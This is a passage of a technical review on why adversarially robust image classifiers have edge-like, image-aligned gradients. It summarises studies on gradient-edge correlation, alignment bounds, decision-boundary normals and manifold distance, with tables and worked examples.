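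The tests do not all measure the same thing, though. As the ℓ∞ budget grew from 1/255 to 8/255, accuracy on saturated Caltech-256 pictures rose steadily, but accuracy on stylised ones fell slightly. If both tests measured reliance on shape, accuracy on both should have moved in the same direction. Saturation changes pixel values without moving anything in the picture, as an ℓ∞ attack does on a much smaller scale, so some of the gain on saturated pictures may come from a general tolerance of pixel changes.

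Zhang and Zhu also filtered the Caltech-256 pictures by spatial frequency. When they kept only the low frequencies, which carry the coarse layout, an ℓ∞-trained network scored 71.1 per cent and the standard one 15.8. When they kept only the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, the scores were 3.6 and 16.5. When they deleted frequencies at random, the two networks scored about the same (73.4 and 73.5). So the robust network depended on different frequencies from the standard one, and was not simply more tolerant of missing information. It was also no better than the other networks at classifying pictures with very low contrast.

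Accuracy on distorted images shows how a network performs when a whole kind of information is removed, which a saliency map cannot show, and it doesn't depend on display choices. But it is measured over a whole test set, so it can't confirm that any particular map marks the right pixels. It does make it more believable that the contours in robust maps reflect what these networks generally use.

Zhang and Zhu warned that the result may depend heavily on the type of attack used in training. Networks they trained against small spatial distortions, which move pixels rather than change their values, were about as vulnerable to projected gradient descent as standard networks.

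### Texture or local shape

Later work disputes the premise that standard networks rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues had tested networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the borrowed "texture" also contains pieces of contour and fills the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage over shape. They instead suppressed one kind of information at a time and compared 12 networks with 20 people on 800 pictures.

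Burgert and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, and 83 per cent when they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 × 6 grid it kept 28 per cent, while people kept 76. Pieces that small still contain texture but not whole parts of an object, such as an ear or a wheel. The researchers conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. The same architecture with a modern training recipe kept 62 per cent on the 6 × 6 grid, so the weakness is not inherent to convolutional networks.

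None of the 12 networks was adversarially trained, but the finding changes how to interpret Zhang and Zhu's results. Their standard network's accuracy fell from 51.5 per cent with 4 × 4 pieces to 10.8 per cent with 8 × 8, which is hard to explain if the network needed only texture. It is safer to say that standard networks rely on small parts and fine detail, while robust ones rely more on the larger arrangement.

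The dispute continues. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025), which uses other distortions, still finds a texture bias in convolutional networks and a near balance in transformers. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no distortion completely removes one kind of information, and that shuffling introduces block-like artefacts. The seams between the pieces are new, sharp edges, so if robust networks are especially sensitive to edges, the seams may cause part of their larger drop on shuffled pictures.

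### The correlation between gradients and edges

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured the gradients directly, using ImageNet and the Swin Transformer. Like other vision transformers, Swin splits a picture into small patches and passes information between them, and it does this within local windows.

To find the edges, they apply two Sobel filters, which estimate how fast brightness changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel. The sum of the two squared results is the oriented energy:

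edge(x) = |g_u ∗ x|² + |g_v ∗ x|²

Here g_u and g_v are the filters and ∗ is convolution, which applies a filter at every position. With the usual Sobel weights, a vertical boundary between black (0) and white (1) gives a horizontal result of 4 and a vertical result of 0, so the energy is 16. A boundary with a tenth of the contrast has an energy of 0.16, and a plain area has an energy of 0.

For each picture they then take the logarithm of the energy and of the gradient's magnitude at every pixel, and compute the Pearson correlation between the two. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the gradient tends to be large where edges are strong. Without logarithms, a few very strong edges would dominate the result. The measure also does not depend on the gradient's overall size, because multiplying every derivative by ten adds the same constant to every logarithm. This matters because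 the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient was 3,892 for a standard Swin network and 37 for a robust one.

The table gives average correlations over 10,000 validation images. The class gradient is a saliency map in the style of Simonyan and colleagues. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Edge correlation, class gradient | Edge correlation, loss gradient |
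|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.2% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Edge regularisation | 76.8% | 35.0% | +0.61 | +0.39 |

The standard network's negative correlations mean that its gradient tends to be larger in flat regions than on edges. Noise unrelated to the image would give a correlation close to zero. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that both networks' maps highlight the same object, but the standard network's map is strongest on the smooth parts and the robust network's on the edges. A standard map may therefore locate the object fairly well even though a person sees no outline in it.

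The correlations are moderate and vary between pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. A correlation of 0.57 means edge strength accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the logarithm of the gradient.

The network with the gradient penalty was trained without adversarial images. The penalty was on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, the dual norm for ℓ∞ perturbations, whereas Ross and Doshi-Velez penalized the squared Euclidean length. The network had the same edge correlation as the adversarially trained one, so adversarial images are not necessary for edge-like gradients. A small gradient and accurate classification are enough, at least in this architecture.

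Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the earlier poor results of gradient penalties on ImageNet to the ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. Training with a penalty requires the derivative of a gradient, which is undefined at such jumps. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty reached a robust accuracy of only 6.8 per cent with ReLUs, but 30.0 per cent with GELUs, which are smooth. The choice of activation hardly mattered for adversarial training (31.6 and 32.6 per cent).

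### Training a network to have edge-like gradients

Edge-like gradients might be a by-product of robustness or help to cause it. To find out, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network on clean images with an extra term that rewards high cosine similarity between a class gradient and the edge map. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so the term does not penalise the gradient's size. At each step they sampled the class from a softmax over doubled logits, which favours the likelier classes. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

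The resulting network had a robust accuracy of 35.0 per cent, about 60 per cent of what adversarial training achieved. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. The experiment shows that pushing gradients towards edges can produce considerable robustness, but it is weaker evidence that the edge pattern itself is responsible, because the gradients probably also became smaller. The extra term did not require this, but a network that withstands attacks on a third of pictures must have a fairly flat loss around those pictures.

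The choice of the class gradient may explain why the two correlations in the last row of the table also differ. The extra term pulls the gradients of all likely classes towards the same edge map. A network could satisfy it by adding one edge-sensitive function to every logit. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that adding the same function to every logit leaves the probabilities and the loss gradient unchanged. The gain in robustness means that such an addition cannot explain all of the alignment, but it may explain part of it.

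Two variants failed. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to align the loss gradient with the edges, the similarity was still 0.00 after 27 epochs (passes through the training set), and the gradients remained noisy. When they aligned the absolute values of the class gradient instead, training succeeded but the network was not robust. It met this objective with derivatives that were large on the edges but switched rapidly between positive and negative. In absolute value, derivatives of 1, −1, 1 and −1 along an edge look like a solid line.

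The second failure matters for anyone who reads saliency maps, because a map drawn from absolute values can closely trace a picture's edges even when the network is as easy to fool as a standard one. The edge correlation also uses absolute values, so it can't distinguish such a network from a robust one.

### Background edges and other architectures

The edge map covers the whole picture, including the background. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues think this makes their correlations too low, because a network that ignores irrelevant objects gets a lower score. But background edges can also make the correlation too high. In a photograph of a dog in front of a fence, a network whose gradient followed every edge equally would score very well, and much of its score would come from the fence. A high correlation therefore does not show that the dog's outline decides the class. Showing this would require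 separate edge maps for the object and the background, or a test that removes one of the two from the picture.

A larger study, *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), suggests that robust gradients do follow edges in general. It compared 38 models, nearly all with adversarially trained image networks, so the comparison was mostly between more and less robust models rather than between standard and robust ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues reduced the loss gradient to its signs, usually smoothed the result a little, and marked the places where it changed most sharply. They did the same for the picture's brightness and measured how far the two sets of marks coincided. Their method compares edges in the gradient with edges in the picture, whereas Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues look at the gradient's strength on each edge.

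Wang and colleagues then check, for every pair of models in a group, whether the model with the greater overlap also better resists a 50-step attack. Guessing would be right half the time. As a control, they repeat the comparison after shuffling the positions of the gradient's values. They use batches of ten pictures, either portraits or photographs of places, and take each model's own output as the label.

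| Group | Portraits | Portraits, gradient shuffled | Places | Places, gradient shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 ImageNet classifiers, ℓ2 attack | 96.9% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 69.1% |
| 14 ImageNet classifiers, ℓ∞ attack | 86.5% | 79.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% |
| 7 image-text models of the CLIP type, ℓ∞ attack | 80.1% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 38.5% |
| 5 versions of LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, ℓ∞ attack | 76.2% | 33.5% | 69.9% | 53.9% |

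Shuffling lowered the average agreement from 83.7 to 62.1 per cent, so the position of the gradient's edges carries information about robustness. But for the ImageNet classifiers, much of the agreement remained and must come from something other than position. The ranking also worked on the portraits and places, which were not chosen to show objects from the classes. This fits a general sensitivity to edges better than a specific sensitivity to the outline of the object being classified.

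The architecture also affects the pattern. In the examples that Wang and colleagues show, the gradients of ResNets, Swin Transformers and ConvNeXts (a modern convolutional design) form continuous lines, while those of plain vision transformers and XCiT, another transformer, look fragmented. The correlation of +0.56 comes from Swin, so it may not carry over to a plain vision transformer with the same robustness.

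One consistent exception to the pattern is ViT-L-14 TeCoA4, a large vision transformer with adversarial training. It had the highest accuracy under the attack of the seven CLIP-type models, 30.4 per cent, but usually ranked fifth by edge overlap.

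## Alignment between image and gradient: Etmann and colleagues, 2019

### Alignment in a linear classifier

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared gradients with edges because people see outlines in the gradients of robust networks. Five years earlier, in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) had compared the gradient with the image itself, using a measure they derived from robustness. They define a classifier's robustness at an image x as the Euclidean length of the smallest change that alters the predicted class, which is the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary. This definition doesn't use the correct label, so researchers can estimate robustness on unlabelled images.

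The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes and no bias, meaning no constant term. Its score is the inner product ⟨x, z⟩ of the image x and the weights z, and the sign of the score decides the class. To reach the boundary, a perturbation e has to bring the score to zero. It can change the score by at most ‖e‖‖z‖, and it does so when it points along z. The distance to the boundary is therefore |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖. Since z is also the gradient of the score, Etmann and colleagues define the alignment of any two-class model with score Ψ as

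α(x) = |⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖

For the linear classifier without bias, alignment and robustness are the same number.

With weights (1, 0), a two-pixel image (3, 4) has a score of 3. The weights have length 1, so the alignment is 3. The boundary consists of all images whose first pixel is zero, and the nearest of them, (0, 4), is also 3 away. With weights (3, 4), the score is 25 and the weights have length 5, so the alignment is 5. The nearest boundary point is now the black image (0, 0), at a distance of 5. No other weights give a higher alignment, because the alignment equals the image's length times the absolute cosine of the angle between image and gradient, which is greatest when the gradient is a multiple of the image.

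This connects a short gradient to one that resembles the image, which the penalty account of adversarial training did not do. Suppose a classifier must give the image (3, 4) a score of 25. Weights of (25/3, 0) and (3, 4) both do so, but the first have a length of 8.3 and the second a length of 5. For a fixed score, the shortest gradient is a scaled copy of the image. A linear classifier's gradient is its weight vector, which is the same for every image and so cannot match them all, but a deep network's gradient can differ from image to image.

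### From the linear case to a deep network

With a bias b, the alignment and the distance to the boundary can differ. The distance becomes |⟨x, z⟩ + b| / ‖z‖, while the alignment α(x) stays the same because b does not affect the gradient. For example, with weights (1, 0) and a bias of −2, the image (3, 4) has an alignment of 3 but is 1 away from the boundary. With a bias of 4, the distance is 7. In general, the distance is at most α(x) + |b|/‖z‖. Shifting the image can account for the bias. For the bias of −2, the alignment at the shifted image (1, 4) is 1, which equals the original image's distance to the boundary.

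Finding the exact distance to the boundary is impractical for a deep network. Etmann and colleagues replace every logit near x with its linear approximation and compute the distance to the nearest boundary of the approximated classifier:

linearised robustness = min over classes j ≠ i of (Ψᵢ(x) − Ψⱼ(x)) / ‖∇Ψᵢ(x) − ∇Ψⱼ(x)‖

Here i is the predicted class. The numerator is its lead over class j, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a perturbation can reduce that lead. Suppose the lead is 2 over one class and 4 over another, and the corresponding gradient differences have lengths 4 and 16. The distances are then 0.5 and 0.25, so the boundary with the second class is nearer, although that class has the lower logit. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of the input space, so the formula is exact if the region around x reaches the boundary, but in practice it usually does not.

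With more than two classes, Etmann and colleagues compute the alignment from the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They also define a binarised alignment, which uses the gradient of the difference between the predicted class's logit and the nearest class's logit. Srinivas and Fleuret's argument about logits supports the binarised version. Adding the same function to every logit can give the ordinary alignment any value up to the image's length without changing any prediction, but it doesn't change the difference between two logits.

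In a typical ReLU network without biases, doubling every pixel value doubles every logit. By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, any function that scales this way satisfies Ψ(x) = ⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩, just as a linear score does. The linearised robustness of such a network therefore equals its binarised alignment exactly, however many layers it has.

Real networks have biases, and Etmann and colleagues prove that each logit then splits into two parts:

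Ψ(x) = ⟨x, ∇ₓΨ(x)⟩ + Σₖ bₖ ∂Ψ/∂bₖ

As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the first part is linear in the image and the second part, which comes from the biases, is constant. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its logit is 3 times that unit's output plus 2. For the image (3, 4), the unit's output is 9 and the logit is 29. The gradient is (6, 3), so the image part is 18 + 12 = 30. The bias part is 3 × (−1) + 2 = −1.

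Let g be the gradient of the lead over the nearest class, and β the bias part of that lead. Then

linearised robustness = |⟨x, g⟩ + β| / ‖g‖ ≤ binarised alignment + |β| / ‖g‖

A second, looser bound uses the ordinary alignment and adds the image's length times the distance between the two gradients, each scaled to length 1. Under both bounds, a very robust network must have either a high alignment or large correction terms, but a high alignment does not guarantee robustness. For example, if ⟨x, g⟩ is 30, β is −25 and ‖g‖ is 10, the binarised alignment is 3 and its bound is 5.5, but the linearised robustness is only 0.5.

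### Experiments on MNIST and ImageNet

Etmann and colleagues produced networks of varying robustness by penalising the squared length of the loss gradient, as Ross and Doshi-Velez had done, rather than by adversarial training. On MNIST they trained 16 small convolutional networks with penalty weights from 10 to 180,000, above which the networks began to degenerate. For ImageNet they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 35 epochs with penalty weights of 10⁴, 10^4.5 and so on up to 10⁷.

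Etmann and colleagues created 1,000 adversarial examples per network from validation images and estimated the distance to the decision boundary with three attacks. The simplest moves along the loss gradient until the prediction changes. The second is projected gradient descent with the ℓ2 norm. The third, the Carlini–Wagner attack, searches directly for the closest adversarial image. The simplest attack sometimes gave extreme values, so they compared medians.

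On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median robustness, whichever attack was used to measure robustness. On MNIST, it rose at first and then levelled off. Linearised robustness was a good substitute for the attacks. In the networks that Etmann and colleagues plotted, it correlated closely across images with the distance that the Carlini–Wagner attack found.

The more robust ImageNet networks had a higher median alignment, but within each network, there was no visible correlation between a photograph's alignment and its distance from the decision boundary. A photograph's alignment therefore did not indicate how hard it was to attack. In an MNIST network, digits with higher alignment did tend to be further from the boundary.

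Etmann and colleagues explain how both findings can be true. They scale each gradient to length 1 and take its inner product with the photograph. In their ImageNet network the median inner product was about zero, so about half the gradients pointed towards their photographs and the rest pointed away. Alignment is the absolute value of the inner product, so its median measures how widely the inner products spread around zero. If five photographs have inner products of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the median alignment is 1. Doubling all five inner products raises the median alignment to 2 but leaves the median inner product at zero.

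The spread can also grow because gradients become smoother, regardless of the object in the picture. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so a smooth pattern tends to have a larger inner product with a photograph, in absolute value, than random noise of the same length. For the plain image (1, 1, 1, 1), a gradient of length 1 with four equal entries has an alignment of 2. If the signs are random, the average alignment is 0.75. Ross and Doshi-Velez had found that a gradient penalty makes maps smoother, so smoothness may account for part of the rise on ImageNet. Comparing each gradient with other photographs as well as its own would test this, but Etmann and colleagues report no such comparison.

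### Local linearity as an explanation

Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the correction terms in their bounds. On ImageNet, the binarised alignment made up less than 55 per cent of the first bound in the least robust network and almost 85 per cent in the most robust. The ordinary alignment's share of the second bound grew about sevenfold. The median size of the image part rose from about 40 to almost 100 per cent of the median lead.

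Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty makes ImageNet networks closer to linear around each photograph. Alignment would then rise both because the network becomes more robust and because alignment follows robustness more closely. This fits their observation that median alignment seemed to grow more than proportionally with robustness.

On MNIST, the image part made up nearly all of the lead until the median linearised robustness reached about 2.4. Beyond that point, its share quickly fell to less than half. The alignment levelled off at about the same point. Etmann and colleagues suggest that their shallow MNIST network was close to linear from the start, and that the penalty then forced it to rely more on its biases. This is plausible because the bias part adds to the lead without lengthening the gradient.

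A network can have a small bias part without being close to linear. A ReLU network without biases has no bias part, but it can compute |x₁ − x₂|, whose gradient reverses when the larger pixel becomes the smaller one. The close match between linearised robustness and the Carlini–Wagner distances is better evidence that the networks are nearly linear up to the decision boundary.

The lack of correlation on ImageNet is also still puzzling. If the bias part is small for most photographs in the most robust network, binarised alignment should nearly equal linearised robustness for each of them. Yet Etmann and colleagues saw no correlation between robustness and ordinary alignment in any of the ImageNet networks, and they write that their observations also hold well for binarised alignment. The difference between the two gradients could explain the result for ordinary alignment, but not for binarised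 alignment. Some photographs may have large bias parts that don't show up in summary figures for 1,000 photographs.

Seven years later, Wang, Luo and colleagues compared linearised robustness with their own edge-overlap measure. The table gives the share of model pairs in which linearised robustness correctly identified the more attack-resistant model.

| Group | Portraits | Places |
|---|---|---|
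| 13 ImageNet classifiers, ℓ2 attack | 86.5% | 89.5% |
| 14 ImageNet classifiers, ℓ∞ attack | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| 7 image-text models, ℓ∞ attack | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| 5 versions of LLaVA, ℓ∞ attack | 62.5% | 55.8% |

Edge overlap did better than linearised robustness in all eight comparisons. Linearised robustness had its best results under ℓ2 attacks, as expected of a formula for Euclidean distance. Its poor results on LLaVA are not a fair test, because a model that writes free text has no competing class to measure a lead over, so Wang, Luo and colleagues had to use 10 minus the loss instead. They consider it an open problem to find a general theory connecting their own measure with robustness.

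### What a high alignment rewards

Alignment depends on how the pixels are encoded, while the distance to the boundary does not. Suppose the two-pixel image (3, 4) is stored as (−2, −1), with 5 subtracted from each value, and each linear classifier gets a bias to compensate. The classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (3, 4) still make the same predictions, and their boundaries are still 3 and 5 away. But both now have an alignment of 2, so alignment no longer distinguishes them. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that shifts, normalisation and the choice of colour space all affect alignment. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* found the same weakness in gradient-times-input, because the values in a gradient-times-input map sum to ⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩, the inner product that alignment also uses.

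A second problem arises where the image is zero, as in the black background of an MNIST digit. Derivatives there add nothing to the inner product but still lengthen the gradient, so they can only lower the alignment. The gap at the top of a 4 helps distinguish it from a 9, but a gradient that marks the gap has a lower alignment as a result. For the image (1, 0), the gradient (1, 0) has an alignment of 1, while (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have 0.71. Alignment therefore can't show whether filling the empty pixel would support or undermine the prediction.

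Alignment also compares the gradient with the image's brightness rather than its edges, although robust gradients were striking because they showed outlines. In a row of pixels (0, 0, 1, 1), the edge lies between the second and third. A gradient of (0, −1, 1, 0), which marks only the edge, has an alignment of 0.71, while a gradient of (0, 0, 1, 1), which copies the bright area, has an alignment of 1.41. Wang, Luo and colleagues object more generally that image values and gradient values are not directly comparable, so they extract edges from both before comparing them.

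The most serious problem is that a gradient can resemble the image more closely without being more faithful to the classifier. For example, the linear classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (3, 4) have alignments of 3 and 5, but their gradients are equally faithful because each is exactly the classifier's weights. The first classifier ignores the second pixel, and its alignment is lower because its gradient correctly leaves that pixel out.

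Alignment can even be higher for an untrained network, at least with other kinds of map. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) studied methods that filter out some terms in the backward pass, such as guided backpropagation. They divided alignment by the image's length, which turns it into a cosine. They proved that in a network with one hidden layer, enough filters and random weights that favour no direction, such a map is approximately the input image. Nie and colleagues had already proved this for guided backpropagation with normally distributed weights, and the new result extends it to more methods and more kinds of random weights.

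On ImageNet pictures, Zheng and colleagues replaced the usual backward rule of a VGG-16 network with a filtering rule, layer by layer from the top. The cosine between image and map rose as they replaced more layers, and it was higher with random weights than with trained ones. The trained network's maps lost the leaves and branches in the background but kept the bird's outline. Losing that detail lowered the cosine, even though someone studying the network would want to know what it discards. The result does not carry over directly to plain gradients, which look like noise in a random network, but it shows that high alignment is not, in general, evidence of faithfulness.

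Etmann and colleagues themselves warn against equating alignment with interpretability. They also suggest using it as a defence, by adding a penalty that is zero only when the gradient is zero or a multiple of the image:

λ(‖x‖²‖∇Ψ(x)‖² − ⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩²)

The first term alone is a gradient penalty, so any gain in robustness might come from smaller gradients rather than better aligned ones. The same difficulty later arose with the edge-regularised network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021) also bases a defence on the bound for binarised alignment, which is meant to ensure that an attacker can change the decision only by altering pixels of the object. Since the bound is an upper limit, raising the alignment allows greater robustness but does not ensure it.

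### Asking a second network to recognise the gradient

Liu and JaJa (2018), in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, had already measured resemblance in another way. They fed gradient maps to a standard CIFAR-10 network as input images and counted how often it gave the right class. This network classified 88.79 per cent of real test images correctly.

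The maps came from two robust networks, one with ordinary adversarial training and one that Liu and JaJa designed. Theirs also used adversarial training, but added an attention module, which weights some image regions more than others, and a penalty on the difference between the network's internal features for clean and perturbed images. Under a 20-step attack, their design was 3.4 and 5.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary adversarial training in the two sizes they tested.

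| Gradient maps of test images | Adversarial training | Liu and JaJa's network |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped at three standard deviations | 26.78% | 30.32% |
| Not clipped | 28.72% | 31.59% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent, so the maps contain information about the class. The more robust design scores higher, which fits the trend Etmann and colleagues later found. But two networks are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in architecture as well as robustness. Liu and JaJa give no score for the gradients of a standard network, so their table does not show how much adversarial training improves the maps. They conclude that their network's gradients align perfectly with the salient features of the data, a strong conclusion given that another network misclassifies about 70 per cent of the maps.

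The score has an advantage over alignment, because a map can be recognisable without matching the picture's brightness pixel by pixel. However, Liu and JaJa's maps show the gradient of the loss, which depends on the correct label. In a linear classifier, this gradient is a weighted combination of the classes' weight vectors. Such a map might look like a typical car, and so be easy to classify, without containing an outline of the particular car in the photograph. Unlike alignment, the score therefore measures whether a map looks like its class rather than its image.

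### Gradients as normals to the decision boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, compare the gradient with the decision boundary rather than with the image. "Normal" in the title refers to the vector perpendicular to the boundary. In a linear classifier the gradient is this vector, and they regard it as the only faithful explanation of the decision because it shows which features separate one side from the other.

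A ReLU network's decision boundary consists of many flat pieces, but the gradient at an image describes only the linear region that contains the image. If the nearest piece of the boundary lies in another region, the gradient may be perpendicular to a boundary that would exist only if the image's own region extended further. This is also one reason attacks with many small steps usually work better than single-step attacks.

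The gap is small if the gradient changes slowly. Let x′ be the closest boundary point to x. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance in the neighbourhood of x that includes x′, then

‖n − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖

where n is the gradient at x′. This follows directly from the definition of λ. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta treat n as the boundary's normal, which is right for a two-class model with one score. With more classes, the normal is the gradient of the difference between two logits, as in Etmann and colleagues' binarised alignment, whereas n comes from a single logit.

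They also analyse randomised smoothing. For a one-layer network, the bound on the difference between the gradients at x and x′ shrinks in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. The gradient of a smoothed network is the SmoothGrad map of the original one, so the bound may explain why SmoothGrad gives clearer pictures. An experiment with 500 images and a ResNet-50 showed the same downward trend as the noise increased.

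For the main test, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta used several attacks to find a nearby boundary point for each of 1,500 ImageNet photographs. They then measured the Euclidean distance between the gradient at the photograph and the gradient at the boundary point.

| ResNet-50 | Average distance to the boundary point | Difference between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.55 | 8.48 |
| Robust, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 2.06 | 2.25 |
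| Robust, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 1.95 | 1.61 |
| Robust, ℓ2 budget 3.0 | 2.62 | 0.41 |

The gradients of the robust networks change less even though the boundary is about four times as far away. But the comparison ignores the size of the gradients, which adversarial training reduces. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) differ by 1.41, and dividing both by 20 reduces the difference to 0.07 without changing the angle between them. Smaller gradients alone could therefore explain much of the roughly twentyfold fall from 8.48 to 0.41. Measuring the angle would show how much closer to perpendicular the robust gradients are.

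Wang, Fredrikson and Datta also tested whether the maps highlight the object, using ImageNet's rectangular boxes around labelled objects. The table compares the plain gradient with the gradient at the boundary point, for the standard network and the one with the ℓ2 budget of 3.0. Higher values are better.

| Measure | Standard, plain | Standard, at boundary | Robust, plain | Robust, at boundary |
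|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of positive pixels with the box | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Share of positive values that lie in the box | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Positive share of all values in the box | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Concentration around the map's centre | 3.92 | 3.88 | 4.10 | 4.12 |

Robust training clearly improved only the second measure. In the standard network, moving to the boundary improved none of the measures, although the gradient at the boundary differs greatly from the gradient at the image. If standard maps were unclear because they miss the direction of the nearest boundary, supplying that direction should have helped. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta conclude that a single piece of boundary is not enough. Their preferred method, integrated gradients with the boundary point as the baseline, raised the second measure to 0.54 in the standard network and 0.74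 in the robust one.

Results within the standard network provide some evidence for their account. Photographs whose gradient was closer to the boundary gradient tended to score better on the first two measures, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.46. The correlations for the other two were −0.19 and 0.07. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta acknowledge that the boxes are an imperfect standard, because some miss relevant objects and others include too much. A faithful map would also get a low score if the network used the background.

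A gradient perpendicular to the decision boundary does not necessarily resemble the image. For example, the weights (1, 0) and (3, 4) are each perpendicular to their own boundary, but only the second pair resembles the image (3, 4). Explaining the outlines in the gradient also requires knowing which way training turns the boundary, which is the subject of work on boundary tilting.

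## How the perturbation budget changes the gradient: CIFAR-10 experiments from 2019 and later tests

A decision boundary can separate two classes perfectly even if its direction has little to do with how their images differ. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjectured that adversarial training corrects this direction, and that a larger perturbation budget corrects it further. Tsipras and colleagues had shown gradients for only one budget per norm on each dataset, soelection of a single budget was replaced in Kim and colleagues' study by a series of budgets. They measured how realistic the trained networks' adversarial images were and how much class information was in the pixels that the gradient ranked highest.

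### Distance from the image manifold

The loss gradient points from an image towards its adversarial version. Kim and colleagues reasoned that if the adversarial version still resembles a real image, the gradient should look meaningful. They therefore measured how far adversarial images are from the data manifold, the surface on which researchers assume natural images lie.

Nobody has a formula for this surface, so they approximated it with a VAE-GAN. This is a generative model whose encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and whose decoder rebuilds the image from the list. During training, another network tries to tell the rebuilt images from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic output. The list had 10 numbers for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and 128 for CIFAR-10. The images that the decoder can produce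 stand in for the manifold, and the distance of an image x from it is

d(x) = ‖x − decoder(encoder(x))‖₂

Suppose images have two pixels, the manifold is the horizontal axis, and the model reconstructs it perfectly. A perturbation of length 2 along the axis moves the image (1, 0) to (3, 0), which is at distance 0 from the manifold. A vertical perturbation of the same length moves the original image to (1, 2), which is at distance 2.

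Kim and colleagues trained networks against 40-step projected gradient descent with the budgets below. They scaled pixel values from −1 to 1, so each budget is half as large on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budgets | ℓ∞ budgets |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 1, 2, 4 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1, 0.4, 1.6 | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 |

They then attacked every network with the same ℓ2 budget of 12, so differences in the adversarial images' distance from the manifold should come mainly from the direction of the perturbations. They chose the ℓ2 norm because an ℓ2 attack follows the gradient's direction, while an ℓ∞ attack distorts it by clipping. On all three datasets, the robust networks' adversarial images lay closer to the manifold than the standard network's, and the distance shrank as the training budget grew.

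Kim and colleagues left out attacks that failed to change the prediction. When a network assigns almost all probability to one class, the loss can be so flat that the computed gradient is zero, and the "adversarial" image is then identical to the original. Including such images would have lowered the average distance, but they give no information about the gradient's direction.

The distance also depends on the generative model. The VAE-GAN loses some detail even when it rebuilds an ordinary test image, so a natural texture can count as a departure from the manifold. A smooth change that the decoder can reproduce counts as realistic even if no photograph would contain it. The distance may therefore have fallen partly because the perturbations were smoother, just as smoothness may have raised the alignment scores of Etmann and colleagues. Kim and colleagues got the same results when they searched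 for the decoder output nearest to each image instead of using the encoder, so the encoder is an unlikely cause, but both methods use the same decoder.

These adversarial images also differ from a saliency map, which shows only the gradient at the original image, whereas the attack moves away from that image in 40 steps and computes a new gradient at each. The attack's ℓ2 budget of 12 is 7.5 times the largest used in the CIFAR-10 training. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes every value by about 11 per cent of the brightness range.

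The final adversarial image reflects that first gradient well only if the gradient keeps its direction throughout the attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients during such attacks. In the early steps, it averaged 0.758 for a network trained with a budget of 0.1 but only 0.198 for one trained with a budget of 0.2. A larger budget therefore does not always make the gradient steadier, and the final adversarial image may be a poor guide to the saliency map of a network trained with a large budget.

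### Tilted boundaries

To explain the trend, Kim and colleagues used an idea that Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016. Images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. In photographs, fine detail is among the features that vary least. A decision boundary is tilted if it separates the classes largely along low-variance directions. Such a boundary can lie very close to the data without misclassifying any of it, and the shortest path from an image across the boundary leads off the manifold.

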